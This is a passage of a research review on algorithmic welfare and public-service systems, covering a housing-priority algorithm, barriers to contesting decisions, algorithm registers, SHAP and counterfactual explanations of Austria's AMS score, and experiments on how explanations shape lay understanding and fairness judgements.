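The problem also occurs outside Poland. AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation* (2025) draws on fieldwork and workshops in eight European countries, including Austria, Denmark and Germany. People affected by automated welfare systems often don't know which systems agencies use, how the systems work or how their own rights are affected. Some welcome the move from personal contact to online services and chatbots, but many, including the most disadvantaged, find it a burden and lose trust in the institutions. Caseworkers get extra tasks while their specialist knowledge counts for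 less, and agencies rarely involve either group in designing the systems. The brief is evidence that these problems occur in very different welfare states, but it gives no figures on how common they are.

Some staff in an American county thought that people without technical training had little to contribute to the design of the county's housing algorithm. Kuo and colleagues (2023) tested this view in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*.

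### Eight comic strips about a housing algorithm

The county has housing for fewer than half of its homeless people. To decide who gets it first, the county uses software that draws on a person's official records to predict three events if they go without housing for the next 12 months: more than four emergency room visits, at least one publicly funded stay in mental-health care, and at least one jail booking. The software combines the predictions into a score from 1 to 10, and people with higher scores get priority.

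Kuo and colleagues recruited 12 people who were or had been homeless, five staff of non-profit services and four county workers. They turned the county's long technical reports into eight comic strips, one for each stage of development, from defining the problem to collecting feedback. Each strip introduced a design choice and left a panel blank for the participant's idea. The researcher then showed some other participants' answers before revealing what the county had chosen.

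The format suited people who read poorly, and a fictional character let them discuss painful subjects without talking about themselves. The researchers met with each person alone, for 108 minutes on average, because homeless participants might not have spoken freely in front of county staff.

Much of the criticism concerned the three predicted events. One service provider said they seemed to measure what homeless people cost powerful institutions, not the harm homeless people suffer. County workers observed that some people go to the emergency room just to get out of the cold. A county worker also said that "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need". Someone who went to the emergency room every week until they moved into a tent may now be in worse health than before. A formerly homeless man had left a hospital in pain after staff searched him for the third time.

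These objections hold however accurate the model is, because even a perfect model would predict only emergency visits. Some participants went further and said that no computer could predict a person's future from such limited data. Their experience gives them much less authority on this claim, because it is about accuracy.

Participants also drew different conclusions from their experience. One service provider thought it unfair that the model ignores race, while several homeless participants, including an African-American, wanted race left out. Questioning applicants instead of using official records had drawbacks too. The county's earlier questionnaire asked people whether they had exchanged sex for money, and the county worried that such questions would force applicants to relive traumatic experiences. One participant said they had obtained housing through a questionnaire by being "a really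 good test taker".

The answers were specific enough to show that lay people can comment on more than how a service treats them. But Kuo and colleagues recruited the homeless participants through county workers and service providers, so they probably did not reach people who avoid services altogether. The county's records also contain the least information about these people.

### Why people who know a decision is wrong may not contest it

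County workers who disagreed with a score could run an alternative assessment, but felt discouraged from doing so. Challenging a decision is even harder for the people it affects. For *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) interviewed applicants for land deeds near Chennai in India and for affordable housing around Boston, along with officials, lawyers and support workers. The agencies did not use algorithms, so the study shows which barriers exist before algorithms are introduced.

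Some people never get the chance to object. Boston applicants generally had ten days to answer a letter from the housing authority, and one official wondered whether people received the letters warning them of a likely refusal. A woman who had been asking about her application for about ten years found she was no longer on the waiting list, and staff told her to reapply.

Others can appeal but are reluctant to. An immigrant from El Salvador appealed successfully with her case manager's help. She still didn't understand why the authority had refused her, and said she wouldn't appeal again because she was grateful to be in the country and didn't want to bother anyone. Residents of one village near Chennai said a local leader had put them lower on the housing list because they hadn't supported him in an election.

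Those who do appeal may not know what to say. A tenant facing eviction from public housing will often apologise and promise it won't happen again. A lawyer would explain that the tenant is in treatment for anxiety and depression and offer a plan, such as a new assessment and a change of medication. American law entitles people with disabilities to "reasonable accommodation". Agencies aren't supposed to insist on that phrase, but one lawyer said they may not help applicants who don't use the right terms.

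Karusala and colleagues therefore argue that people need someone to go through the process with them, as well as information. In India, support workers kept dated copies of applications and had officials sign them at each follow-up, so that nobody could claim the papers had never arrived. Some developers have begun to design for such helpers. For *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop* (2026), Schmude, Pahr and colleagues worked with social counsellors on an interface for challenging a system that detects welfare fraud. The counsellors prioritised information about procedure and wanted explanations that were short and considerate of their clients' feelings.

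An agency should be careful about treating a small number of appeals as proof that its system makes few mistakes. The promise of an appeal to a human official may also mean little to people who have tried to appeal.

### Single cases and error rates

Kuo and colleagues interviewed a county worker who was trying to get housing for a man with schizophrenia. The man had lived in abandoned buildings for two years, but the software had given him a score of only 3. This case shows that the model can badly underrate the needs of someone who is seriously ill, but not how often it does so.

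Comparing groups is even harder. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 10% of men and 15% of women, and a caseworker who recognises every error has 25 clients of each sex. On average, she will see two or three wrongful rejections among the men and about four among the women. But in roughly 37 out of 100 such caseloads, she will, by chance, see no more wrongful rejections among the women than among the men. Across 5,000 clients, the difference would be obvious.

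Experience also makes some errors more visible than others. In the Viennese test of the AMS model for young adults, five in 100 would have missed out on support they needed, and they would have had good reason to complain. Another 29 would have received support they didn't need, but they would probably credit the course for their new job, and their counsellors might well agree. Anyone who relied on these people's accounts would therefore miss the more common error.

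Caseworkers' knowledge of their clients doesn't necessarily make them good forecasters either. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) cites comparative studies in which algorithms predicted long-term unemployment more accurately than caseworkers did. Caseworkers' judgement can still improve outcomes in other ways. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores families when someone reports possible child abuse or neglect. According to an analysis cited in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the rate at which the county took up reports, and workers reduced it to 9%. No worker could have discovered this from their own cases, because it took pooled data that agencies have and claimants don't.

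Pooled data is also incomplete, because an error rate covers only what somebody recorded. If the man who walked out of the hospital stays away from hospitals, the housing model will probably give him a low score. A test against hospital records would count that score as correct because he made no visits, so the model would appear more accurate the more he avoided help.

Error rates also count all errors of one kind equally, so a false accusation that a claimant clears up with one phone call counts the same as one that bankrupts a family. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, writes that fraud-detection algorithms have wrongly accused thousands of benefit recipients, with consequences that include bankruptcy, job loss and psychological trauma.

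People with experience of a service are therefore most useful for working out what an agency should count, but someone still has to collect the data. For example, the county could test the county worker's idea that a sudden stop in emergency visits signals danger. It already knows who stopped coming, but it would have to send outreach workers to find out what happened to them.

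## What lay people ask and what public bodies disclose

People want to know more about a system than how often it makes mistakes. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied what else they ask by giving each of 24 people half an hour to question a researcher about one of two systems. Six job counsellors and six current or former job seekers discussed the AMS algorithm. The other twelve, most of them retired, discussed a wristband that raises the alarm when an elderly person falls.

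None of the participants had much experience with algorithms. They were asked to imagine voting in a small citizens' referendum. For the first 15 minutes, they asked whatever came to mind. For the next 15, they also had a list of questions collected from AI developers and designers. The researcher answered aloud, using published information. At the end, all but one participant wrote yes or no on a ballot.

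| Category | Questions | What participants wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 43 | What data the developers used, where it came from, whether it is correct, representative and secure |
| System details | 187 | Which features count and why, what the output looks like, what mistakes are likely |
| Usage | 89 | How staff will work with it, how to correct it, how someone could misuse it, what it costs |
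| Context | 69 | Why the agency wants it, who is responsible, what will follow, whether it is right to use it |

(The paper's subtotals for context add up to 78.)

These counts overstate lay people's interest in technology. Participants asked most of the questions about data, and many of those about system details, only after seeing the experts' list, and some simply read questions out from it. One job-seeker who did so did not understand what it meant to "train" a system on data. The main exception was questions about the features. Participants asked 31 of these, 28 of them about the AMS algorithm, and most came before anyone had seen the list.

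The experts' list contained no questions from the usage and context categories, which include some of the most practical ones. A counsellor, for example, asked about the options for correcting the system. A job-seeker wanted to see the results of any analysis done on them and asked, "Is there such a thing as a right of appeal?"

What people asked also depended on the system. Participants discussing the wristband asked whether they could shower with it, while those discussing the AMS algorithm asked more about its purpose and its effect on conversations between counsellors and job-seekers. Schmude and colleagues explain this difference using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between kinds of explanation. An alarm clock buzzes because a circuit has closed, because its makers designed it to wake people at a set time, and because its owner wants to get to work without rushing. All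 three explanations are true, but someone who distrusts the employment service and asks why it scores people is unlikely to be satisfied with an explanation of the mechanism.

The answers changed many people's views of the AMS algorithm's risks and benefits, though not all in the same direction. One counsellor learned that the feature for the regional labour market was also a proxy for where a person lived, and called this "quite discriminatory". Five participants voted for the algorithm and six against, while eleven of twelve voted for the wristband.

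The study is small, and half of those who discussed the AMS algorithm were counsellors, not people it would have scored. People may also ask a researcher in person questions they would never look up on a website. But the study shows which questions a purely technical explanation is likely to leave unanswered.

### Two expert explanations of one score

Experts often explain a prediction by feature importance, which divides the prediction among the features that produced it. The best-known method, SHAP, starts from a baseline, swaps in the person's own features one at a time and records how much each swap changes the prediction. The order of the swaps can affect these amounts, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders.

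The Austrian shop assistant's score shows why. The baseline here is the model's reference person, a man without care duties, whose weights sum to 0.10. Hers sum to 0.61, and SHAP divides the difference of 0.51 among her features. The model counts care duties only for women, so giving the man care duties first changes nothing, and changing his gender then lowers the sum by 0.29. Changing his gender first lowers the sum by 0.14, and adding care duties then lowers it by another 0.15. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives −0.215 for being a woman and −0.075 for care duties. The other features keep their printed weights of +0.65 for her earlier unemployment, +0.28 for her apprenticeship and −0.13 for her age. SHAP therefore makes gender look more important than the printed equation does, although the model is the same. A different baseline, such as the average job-seeker, would change the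 numbers again.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the person's data that would have led to a different result. The shop assistant is about 0.05 short of the high group. Without care duties, she would have a 68% chance and be in the high group. The same would be true if she were under 30. Neither change is much use as advice. She may also prefer to stay in her current group, because people in the high group were to lose access to longer courses.

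| Her question | Feature importance | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| What counted most? | Her earlier unemployment, which raised her score | Only shows what would change her group |
| What would put me in another group? | Not answered | Being under 30, or having no care duties |
| Does a higher score bring more help or less? | Not answered | Not answered |
| Why does the agency score people? | Not answered | Not answered |
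| Who is responsible? | Not answered | Not answered |
| Can I object? | Not answered | Not answered |

Even someone who knows how to object may get little help from these methods. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision because it is wrong from accepting it and trying to change one's circumstances. Counterfactuals are better suited to changing one's circumstances. Suppose the model puts the shop assistant and a woman who differs from her only in care duties in different groups, and the shop assistant believes they belong in the same one. If she is right, the model has misjudged at least one of them, but the explanation does not show whether she was misjudged.

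Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that, by an agency's own standards, should persuade it to reverse a decision. One is incorrect data. If the AMS had wrongly recorded care duties for the shop assistant, correcting the entry would move her to the high group. Another is relevant evidence that the model ignores, such as a job-seeker's written job offer.

The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models. If the AMS had built ten such models, and seven put her in the middle group and three in the high group, at least three would be wrong about her, whichever group was correct. Unless the agency had a reason to prefer the model it chose, there would be at least a 30% chance that this model was wrong about her. Agencies rarely have a reason to volunteer this figure, and a claimant can't calculate it.

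This approach takes the agency's goals and cut-offs as given, so it doesn't help someone who thinks the agency shouldn't use gender at all. Freiesleben and colleagues do accept that people can also object on ethical grounds.

### What the Swedish letters left out

Most job-seekers will never see a technical explanation of an algorithmic decision, such as a SHAP value, but they may get a letter about the decision. In *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, Berman (2024) analysed the wording of letters from Sweden's public employment service about Prepare and Match, a support programme it launched in 2020. The service used a neural network, a type of model whose calculations are hard for people to follow, to help decide who could join.

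The network estimated each person's chance of finding a job within six months. The software then combined this estimate with how long the person had currently been unemployed and placed them in one of three groups: too near to the job market, suitable for the programme, or too far from the job market. Caseworkers were supposed to follow the recommendation in most cases, and had to contact a special working group if they wanted to overrule a refusal.

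In the example Berman translates, the recipient learned that the agency had used statistics to assess "how near you are to the job market" and thought a supervisor in the programme would help most. The four factors that had contributed most to the assessment were unemployment duration, unemployment history, city of residence and working time. The agency's website listed all 26 types of information it used. The agency gave people it turned down written reasons only if they asked.

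The recipient could not learn whether living in that city had counted for or against them, or what length of unemployment the agency had recorded. A bare list like this can easily mislead. If the Austrian shop assistant read that her "unemployment history" had mattered, she would probably assume it had lowered her score, when it had raised her score more than any other factor.

The Swedish list was also unreliable. Unemployment duration always came first, although the letter introduced the factors with the words "in your case". The software chose the other three with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's results for people similar to the job-seeker. LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction. It also explained only the estimated job chance, not the final decision, so the letter could list a factor that counted against the decision. In Berman's example,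 the agency considers a 50-year-old who has been out of work for two weeks too near to the job market. The letter might list age as a reason, even though age had lowered the person's estimated chance of a job.

The most serious omission concerned the cut-offs between the groups, not the neural network. The agency adjusted them from time to time, partly to keep enrolment within its budget. Someone could therefore be classed as "too far away from the job market" because the agency had moved a cut-off, and would not know it.

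Berman contrasts the list of four factors given to a job-seeker with a letter from Sweden's social insurance agency about a reduction in sickness benefit. The agency wrote that the recipient had worked 24 hours a week, more than half-time, for over three months, and that it had concluded that their ability to work had improved. The recipient could dispute the hours or the conclusion, but the list gives the job-seeker nothing comparable to dispute.

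Better wording would have solved part of the problem. Berman suggests stating the job-seeker's need for support on a scale from 0 to 10 and the range that currently qualifies for the programme. To explain how it reached an estimate, the employment service would have needed a simpler model than the network, but this need not have reduced accuracy. In the service's own tests, the network was right in 68% of cases, a simple linear model in 66%, and a small decision tree combined with six linear models in 74%.

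Berman studied the first version of the programme, which was replaced in April 2023, and did not test the letters on job-seekers. Some job-seekers may have guessed correctly what the factors meant, but none could have worked out a cut-off that the agency had left out.

### Who reads an algorithm register

An algorithm register is a public list in which an authority describes the algorithms it uses. Anyone can consult it at any time, whereas a letter reaches people only after a decision. The Dutch national register began in December 2022 with 109 algorithms from 14 organisations, and the interior ministry's target for 2026 is 1,600 descriptions, according to NL Digital Government.

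In 2021, Rotterdam's Court of Auditors found that welfare recipients could not know why the city's algorithm had selected them for checks, according to a parliamentary question published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. The auditors' 2024 report was much milder, according to Gemeente.nu, a news site for Dutch municipalities. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditors still found it unclear whom the city's algorithm register was meant to inform.

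The national register has a similar problem. ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023) identified nine audiences for it, from citizens and journalists to regulators and companies. The researchers held 43 conversations, only four of them with citizens, though the project team had earlier spent two days talking to people in libraries. Of the 50 people interviewed, 27 thought the register worked well, but many could not find the page listing all the algorithms without the researcher's help. Interviewees also came across many empty fields. Some suggested making it easier to search by organisation, since people with a problem usually know which organisation they are dealing with but not the algorithm's name.

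For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people who develop or use Dutch registers and analysed 33 policy documents. She found that public bodies disclose information selectively, and that regulators and watchdog groups don't find the registers useful. Some omissions are deliberate and defensible. The Dutch consumer and market regulator told NL Digital Government that it describes certain algorithms only in broad terms because full details could undermine its supervision. A welfare agency could make the same argument about fraud detection.

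Still, Nieuwenhuizen thinks that registers may discipline the organisations that have to fill them in. An official who must describe an algorithm's risks may have to look into them first, so a register could be useful even if no citizens read it.

### Mapping a welfare system from its register entry

De Troya and colleagues tested how much outsiders could learn from one entry. The entry concerned Avola, software that caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city use to check whether people qualify for welfare benefits. Avola is a rule engine, meaning it applies coded legal rules and does not learn from data. The study had eight participants: four municipal employees, two people from a municipal ombudsman's office (which mediates between residents and the city) and two from civil society organisations.

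Six of the eight took part in the mapping workshops. Each received a large printed map of the system, which the researchers had drawn from the register entry and a few other public documents. They worked alone for 40 minutes, adding missing people, organisations and connections and marking whatever they found unclear, then compared notes for another 40 minutes. The researchers merged the six maps and used the result for a safety analysis, using a method that engineers developed for industries such as aviation. The method starts with the losses to be prevented, such as the wrongful denial of benefits. Analysts then set out who controls what and who reports back to whom, and look for places where a control could fail.

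The register entry for Avola did not show several hazards. According to the register, caseworkers make the final decision, but a civil society participant pointed out that it gave no information about the conditions in which they do so. Caseworkers who depart from Avola's recommendation must justify themselves in writing, and quality-assurance staff check their reasons. An ombudsman employee said that the personal data Avola retrieves could be out of date. A caseworker who trusts Avola because it "implements the law" might miss the mistake and turn down someone who is eligible.

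If that person complained, the complaint would go back to the caseworker handling the case. The city did not track Avola's error rates, so it might treat 50 complaints about one faulty rule as 50 separate incidents. Austria's miscalculated unemployment benefits show how many people one such rule can affect.

The entry's only information on risk assessments was "FRAIA: Yes; DPIA: Yes". The abbreviations stand for a fundamental rights and a data protection impact assessment. City staff let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment. It contained no evidence of rights violations, but in the section on how the city measured errors, someone had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. It also mentioned "legal tests" of the software without describing them. An ombudsman or a court would have difficulty judging Avola on this basis.

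The hazards are scenarios, and de Troya and colleagues do not report that anyone lost benefits because of them. Not all of them came from the participants' maps, since the missing error rates and vague tests came to light only because the city shared an internal document. The study is better evidence of how little an outsider can check from the register than of Avola being unsafe.

The two ombudsman employees were also the least interested in the maps. One of them said that the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power" and that ombudsmen care more about what happens to the citizen than about how the system works. One description would not suit everyone, even among professionals, because the civil society participants wanted to know what type of algorithm Avola was, who had taken part in the assessments and whether these covered the current version.

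### Citizens or intermediaries

The Rotterdam auditors and Nieuwenhuizen have suggested aiming registers less at citizens and more at intermediaries, such as oversight bodies and watchdog groups. De Troya and colleagues are sympathetic, arguing that people don't need technical or legal knowledge to notice an injustice but often need it to get redress. The civil society participants expected that few citizens would manage a freedom-of-information request, but that journalists, academics and groups like their own would. Unlike a single claimant, an ombudsman may also hear from many people with the same problem.

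Lay people often seek other people's help in judging a system. Several of the people Schmude and colleagues interviewed wanted to know what job-centre staff, relatives or the researcher thought, and one asked, "Would you have said yes to this system?" Schmude and colleagues recommend working with civil society organisations that already help people with financial or legal problems, but warn that people can become too dependent on the person they ask.

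Meijen and Gujela, by contrast, want registers to be accessible to non-experts and to pay attention to citizens' experience of using them, because public trust depends on it. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, likewise argue that disclosure should relate to people's own lives and enable them to act. They distinguish it from "nominal" transparency, where information is public but its audience can't use it. Disclosure also matters for a practical reason, since an ombudsman usually hears about a case only after someone complains, and claimants who don't know that software was involved, or what data it used, may never do so. Claimants are also the people most likely to notice that the agency has the wrong rent or marital status on file.

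Intermediaries can't simply take over from lay people, because they also struggle to get information. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) asked the country's ten largest municipalities for the impact assessments of their algorithms. Eight missed the legal deadline for deciding on the request.

Agencies could resolve much of the disagreement by writing different texts for different readers. A claimant needs a letter that states what data the agency used, what it concluded from them, how to object and who can help. An ombudsman or a watchdog group needs the tests, the error counts and the full assessments, most of which would be useless in a claimant's letter. These are separate tasks, and the Swedish service failed at the first while the Dutch city failed at the second.

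Neither text would be enough for members of a mini-public, who have no decision of their own to contest and no training in reading audits. Like the people with the ballots in Schmude and colleagues' study, they have to judge whether a system should exist. They need to know its purpose, its likely errors and who would bear them, and they need someone they can question when this information is unclear.

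## How an explanation becomes understanding

Before someone can vote sensibly on a system, they have to follow the explanation, remember it, apply it to cases it didn't cover and decide whether the results are acceptable. In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) studied these steps with 30 participants, using the AMS algorithm as the example. One participant, a 24-year-old car mechanic, read the explanation, struggled to repeat it and then called one of the algorithm's decisions fair because it matched his own view. A 26-year-old mechanic, who had talked the explanation through with a researcher, argued that a job-seeker's score was too low and that the employee who confirmed it was even more unfair than the algorithm.

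### Six ways to understand a score

The study takes its definition of understanding from the education researchers Grant Wiggins and Jay McTighe, who hold that people understand something when they can use what they know flexibly in new situations. Someone who can only recite the cut-offs of 66% and 25% may not understand them. Wiggins and McTighe list six abilities, or facets, which the table applies to the Austrian shop assistant and her 65% score.

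| Facet | What the person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Give reasons and make connections | She is in the middle group because the high group starts above 66% |
| Interpret | Make the subject personal through a story or comparison | The score is like a car insurance premium, which also depends on what similar people did |
| Apply | Use the knowledge in a different case | Without care duties, she would move to the high group |
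| Take perspective | See the wider picture and question it | Do data from past years still fit a labour market that is short of staff? |
| Empathise | Sense what another person feels or values | It must hurt to learn that having a child lowered her score |
| Self-reflect | Notice how one's own beliefs and circumstances affect one's view | I may find the score harmless because I would get a good one |

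Schmude and colleagues call explaining, applying and taking perspective "analytical", and the other three facets "emotional".

### The Vienna experiment

The researchers recruited 30 participants in two cafés, a car repair garage and an employment office. Five worked for the employment service or similar institutions, five were looking for work, and 22 had a university degree.

Everyone saw the same flowchart about Hannah, a fictional job-seeker. It shows her registration and then the scoring formula, which compares her with a standard group of young men with secondary schooling. She ends up in the middle group, and an employee confirms this.

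Ten people read comments beside the chart, and ten clicked buttons in a web version to open the same comments. The researcher explained each step aloud to the remaining ten, who could interrupt with questions. The other two groups could ask questions only at the end.

Participants then worked on new cases without being able to look back at the explanation. For each of three job-seekers, they suggested support measures and estimated the person's chances. The researcher then revealed what the algorithm and the employee had decided, and participants said whether each decision was fair. Next, they explained how the algorithm would handle a woman with care duties, and why it ranked a similar man without care duties higher. The session ended with an interview about using the algorithm in society.

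All six facets appeared, but nobody showed all of them. Several people combined up to four in one answer. Job-seekers tended to empathise, and one of them, aged 51, objected that the numbers did not reflect why someone had lost their job. People who had never dealt with the agency were more likely to take perspective, for example by considering how useful the score was as advice for caseworkers. Self-reflection often began when someone answered differently about scoring everyone than about being scored themselves. One woman said the algorithm would not put her at a disadvantage, because she was well educated and had no care duties, but that she would object if she were less privileged.

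In *Applying Interdisciplinary Frameworks to Understand Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) treat an answer with several facets as a sign of higher understanding, which is debatable. In one of their examples, a participant rejected the algorithm's assessment of an experienced older man because employers in sectors such as catering were too short of staff to mind his age. The objection is sensible, but someone who had never seen the flowchart could have made it. The researchers acknowledge that they could not easily separate people's understanding of the algorithm from their understanding of public employment, and that no facet fitted strong emotional statements. They also found that people with high understanding reflected more on themselves, but this is partly true by definition because self-reflection is one of the facets.

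### What the conversation added

People who heard the explanation in conversation talked more, and they interpreted, empathised and reflected more often. They gathered few additional facts, seldom asking more than four or five brief factual questions, mostly to confirm something already on the chart. But they also asked why the agency wanted the algorithm, why young men were the standard group and where discrimination begins. The researcher left these larger questions for the interview, where people used them as starting points.

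Those who read the text had more trouble understanding. The younger mechanic said it was easier when someone explained things and he could keep asking until he got it. Of the 20 people in the other two groups, only one would have preferred text.

However, the groups also differed in average age, which was about 50 for conversation, 33 for text and 34 for the web version. The conversation group also included three of the five staff members and at least three job-seekers, who tended to empathise anyway. People who talk more also have more chances to show a facet of understanding.

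Ten people per format are too few to tell whether the format makes a difference. If half of all people showed empathy whatever the format, the number showing it in two groups of ten would still differ by at least three about a quarter of the time, by chance alone. The researchers also deliberately published no counts of the facets, so readers can't judge how large the differences were.

A small sample is better for finding out what kinds of reaction exist. A reaction shared by one person in ten has a 96% chance of appearing at least once among 30 randomly chosen people. These 30 were not chosen at random, and because so many were graduates, the study probably missed some difficulties common among people with less schooling.

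### From understanding to a fairness judgement

Every participant could make at least a basic judgement of fairness, but those who had struggled with the explanation gave much less detail. The two mechanics are the clearest example, since they were close in age and had both completed an apprenticeship. Personal circumstances also mattered, as when the 51-year-old job-seeker thought that a man of 49 should already receive the extra support planned for people over 50.

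Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) hypothesise in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* that people judge fairness mainly against their own understanding of how a system works. The Vienna results fit this hypothesis but are weak evidence for it, because articulate people would probably show more facets of understanding and give more detailed reasons about fairness even if neither caused the other.

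Some participants declined to call the algorithm fair or unfair. One preferred words such as "realistic", and others argued that an objective algorithm could be neither. Schmude and colleagues consider this argument flawed, and people can indeed judge the choice of cut-offs and features. But the participants had a point if they meant that agencies rather than algorithms treat people unfairly. They might have answered more readily if asked whether the AMS may refuse someone a course because of a score.

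### Forgetting, failing to apply and not noticing

Forgetting is one of the three barriers to understanding that Wiggins and McTighe describe. In the study, participants who forgot the explanation recalled it wrongly, and this was more of a problem for those with less education. The study's design was partly responsible. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) notes about its own test that answers people give after an explanation has disappeared reflect short-term memory as well as comprehension. The organisers of a mini-public can avoid much of this problem by leaving the flowchart in front of participants.

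Someone may also remember an explanation but not be able to use it. The younger mechanic said he had "halfway understood" and knew that the agency took people's data, but he couldn't say what happened next.

The remaining barrier is being unaware that one has misunderstood. The researchers found few cases, probably because this is hard to recognise in an interview. A person who gives a wrong answer may be sure of it or may be guessing. To tell the difference, researchers have to compare how well people say they understand with how well they do on a test.

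Self-reported understanding is a poor guide on its own to how well people understand a system. In their later study of people's questions, Schmude and colleagues found that only four of the 24 participants said beforehand that they did not understand the system well. After participants had spent half an hour getting answers, most ratings were unchanged and some had fallen. People also meant different things by a high rating. One was satisfied that the basic classification made sense, but still wondered how the developers had created the algorithm.

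### Why reported and tested understanding differ

An experiment on university admissions shows that people can learn more than they realise. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed 199 people a model that, like the printed AMS equation, adds up weighted features (*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*). A control group saw only a list of the features. Some of the others also saw a bar chart of how the weights added up to a decision (the "open" versions below), and some could change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed. Everyone then answered 12 test questions. For a few questions, the researchers hid the names of the features so that nobody could rely on common sense about good grades.

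| Version | Correct answers out of 12 | Reported understanding, 1 to 7 | Extra minutes compared with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of features only | 4.6 | 4.7 | – |
| Fixed examples, closed | 5.2 | 5.0 | 1 |
| Fixed examples, open | 6.0 | 5.0 | 3 |
| Adjustable, closed | 6.9 | 5.3 | 5 |
| Adjustable, open | 7.5 | 5.4 | 7 |

Showing participants the model's inner workings raised their scores by about one correct answer but did not significantly raise their reported understanding. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart revealed how complicated the model was, which led people to underestimate how well they understood it. Letting people experiment with the model raised both their scores and their reported understanding, but took several more minutes. None of the versions changed how much people trusted the algorithm. Participants with more technical experience reported better understanding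 but scored no higher, while those with a degree answered about one more question correctly but did not report better understanding.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, found the opposite effect. Their participants, 107 online and 40 under supervision, acted as private lenders and saw an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. Colours in a table of loan requests showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction, according to SHAP. In the online group, average reported understanding rose from 4.3 to 4.8 out of 7 when the colours appeared. Yet these participants correctly predicted the AI's output in only 2.7 of 8 test questions on average, compared with 1.9 expected from guessing. After they saw their results, their rating fell to 3.6, lower than before the explanation. The supervised group did slightly better on the test,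 with 2.9 correct answers, and its rating also fell.

People think they know how something works until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. One cause is that people mistake knowing the names of the parts for knowing how the parts work together. Someone who has read that the AMS algorithm uses gender, age and job history may feel well informed without knowing how these combine into a score.

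The two experiments are compatible if people become cautious when they see a model's complexity and confident when it is hidden. Cheng and colleagues showed the whole calculation, while the colours in the loan study hid how features interacted. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) supports this reading. Its participants found a model's full architecture hard to understand and still not detailed enough. With the explanations they found easiest, they understood the stated content well but misread the unstated limits.

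More recent studies also found that people's ratings may not reflect whether an explanation taught them anything. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for fictional people to claim Social Security, the US state pension. After each practice case, one group read an empty explanation, such as that filing at 70 produces the most benefits. Another read a useful one, which said that people who live long gain from higher monthly payments, and a third read none. In the test, the group given useful explanations was wrong by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for the group given empty ones and 2.9 for the group given none. But the two groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the AI that gave them. In *Digital Contact Tracing* (2025), even people who got no comprehension questions right reported that their understanding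 had improved, from an average of 2.8 to 4.

How well people say they understand an explanation can match how well they score on it when the explanation covers something simple. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020) gave people a fully stated fairness rule, and those who reported understanding it well also tended to score well.

### Whether a chatbot can replace the researcher

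A chatbot could save the researcher's time that the Vienna conversations took, but in one study it helped people understand a model about as much as a fixed list of questions and answers did. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people charts explaining a model that predicts bike rentals, along with either a chatbot or the list. The chatbot group answered 50% of the questions about the model correctly, and the list group answered 47%.

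*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared several formats for explaining AI advice to 306 people who judged loan applications. Those who could chat with GPT-4 were worst at naming the features that mattered most to the model. When participants' first answers were right and the AI's advice was wrong, those without explanations kept their answers 57% of the time, compared with 29% for those with a dashboard of explanations and 11% for those with GPT-4.

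GPT-4 is far behind current models. A newer model might explain more clearly, but it might also be more persuasive. Neither experiment compared a chatbot with a person. Together, they suggest that being able to ask questions does not by itself improve tested understanding, although the Vienna experiment did not score understanding.

### How much technical understanding a vote requires

The younger mechanic said he didn't know the formula, but he hardly needed it. People need different information depending on why they support or oppose a system. Someone who thinks the state should never score men and women differently only has to know that gender is one of the features, but someone who fears that women will lose support also has to know what each group receives. A job-seeker in the conversation group asked whether women automatically get fewer points. If she was worried about losing support,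 answering only "yes" would have misled her, because a lower score could bring more help.

People need error rates to argue about accuracy, and Hannah's flowchart showed how a score is produced but not how often it is wrong. Lay people find this kind of information hard to understand. In *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (2019), participants without special help answered 63% of all comprehension questions correctly, but only 37% of those about trade-offs, where improving a model in one respect makes it worse in another. Better displays raised the scores. Afterwards, 22% of participants trusted the algorithm more and 25% trusted it less, so the information did not consistently increase trust.

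More technical detail can even hinder people. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) found that people who could see a model's internal workings were worse at correcting its mistakes, apparently because the extra detail distracted them from unusual cases. Conversely, participants in the bike study made better predictions than the deliberately flawed model, although they could answer only half the questions about it. They may have relied on what they already knew about weather and cycling, much as a caseworker can recognise an absurd score without knowing how the software produced it.

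People also accept procedures they don't fully understand. Most participants in *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a field trial of an algorithm for dividing a public budget among projects, thought the process was fair even when some details were unclear to them. This can be reasonable if they have grounds to trust the organisers, but their approval is then weak evidence about the algorithm itself. Organisers also shouldn't take agreement as a sign of comprehension, since in the 2020 study of a fairness rule, people who disagreed with the rule understood it better.

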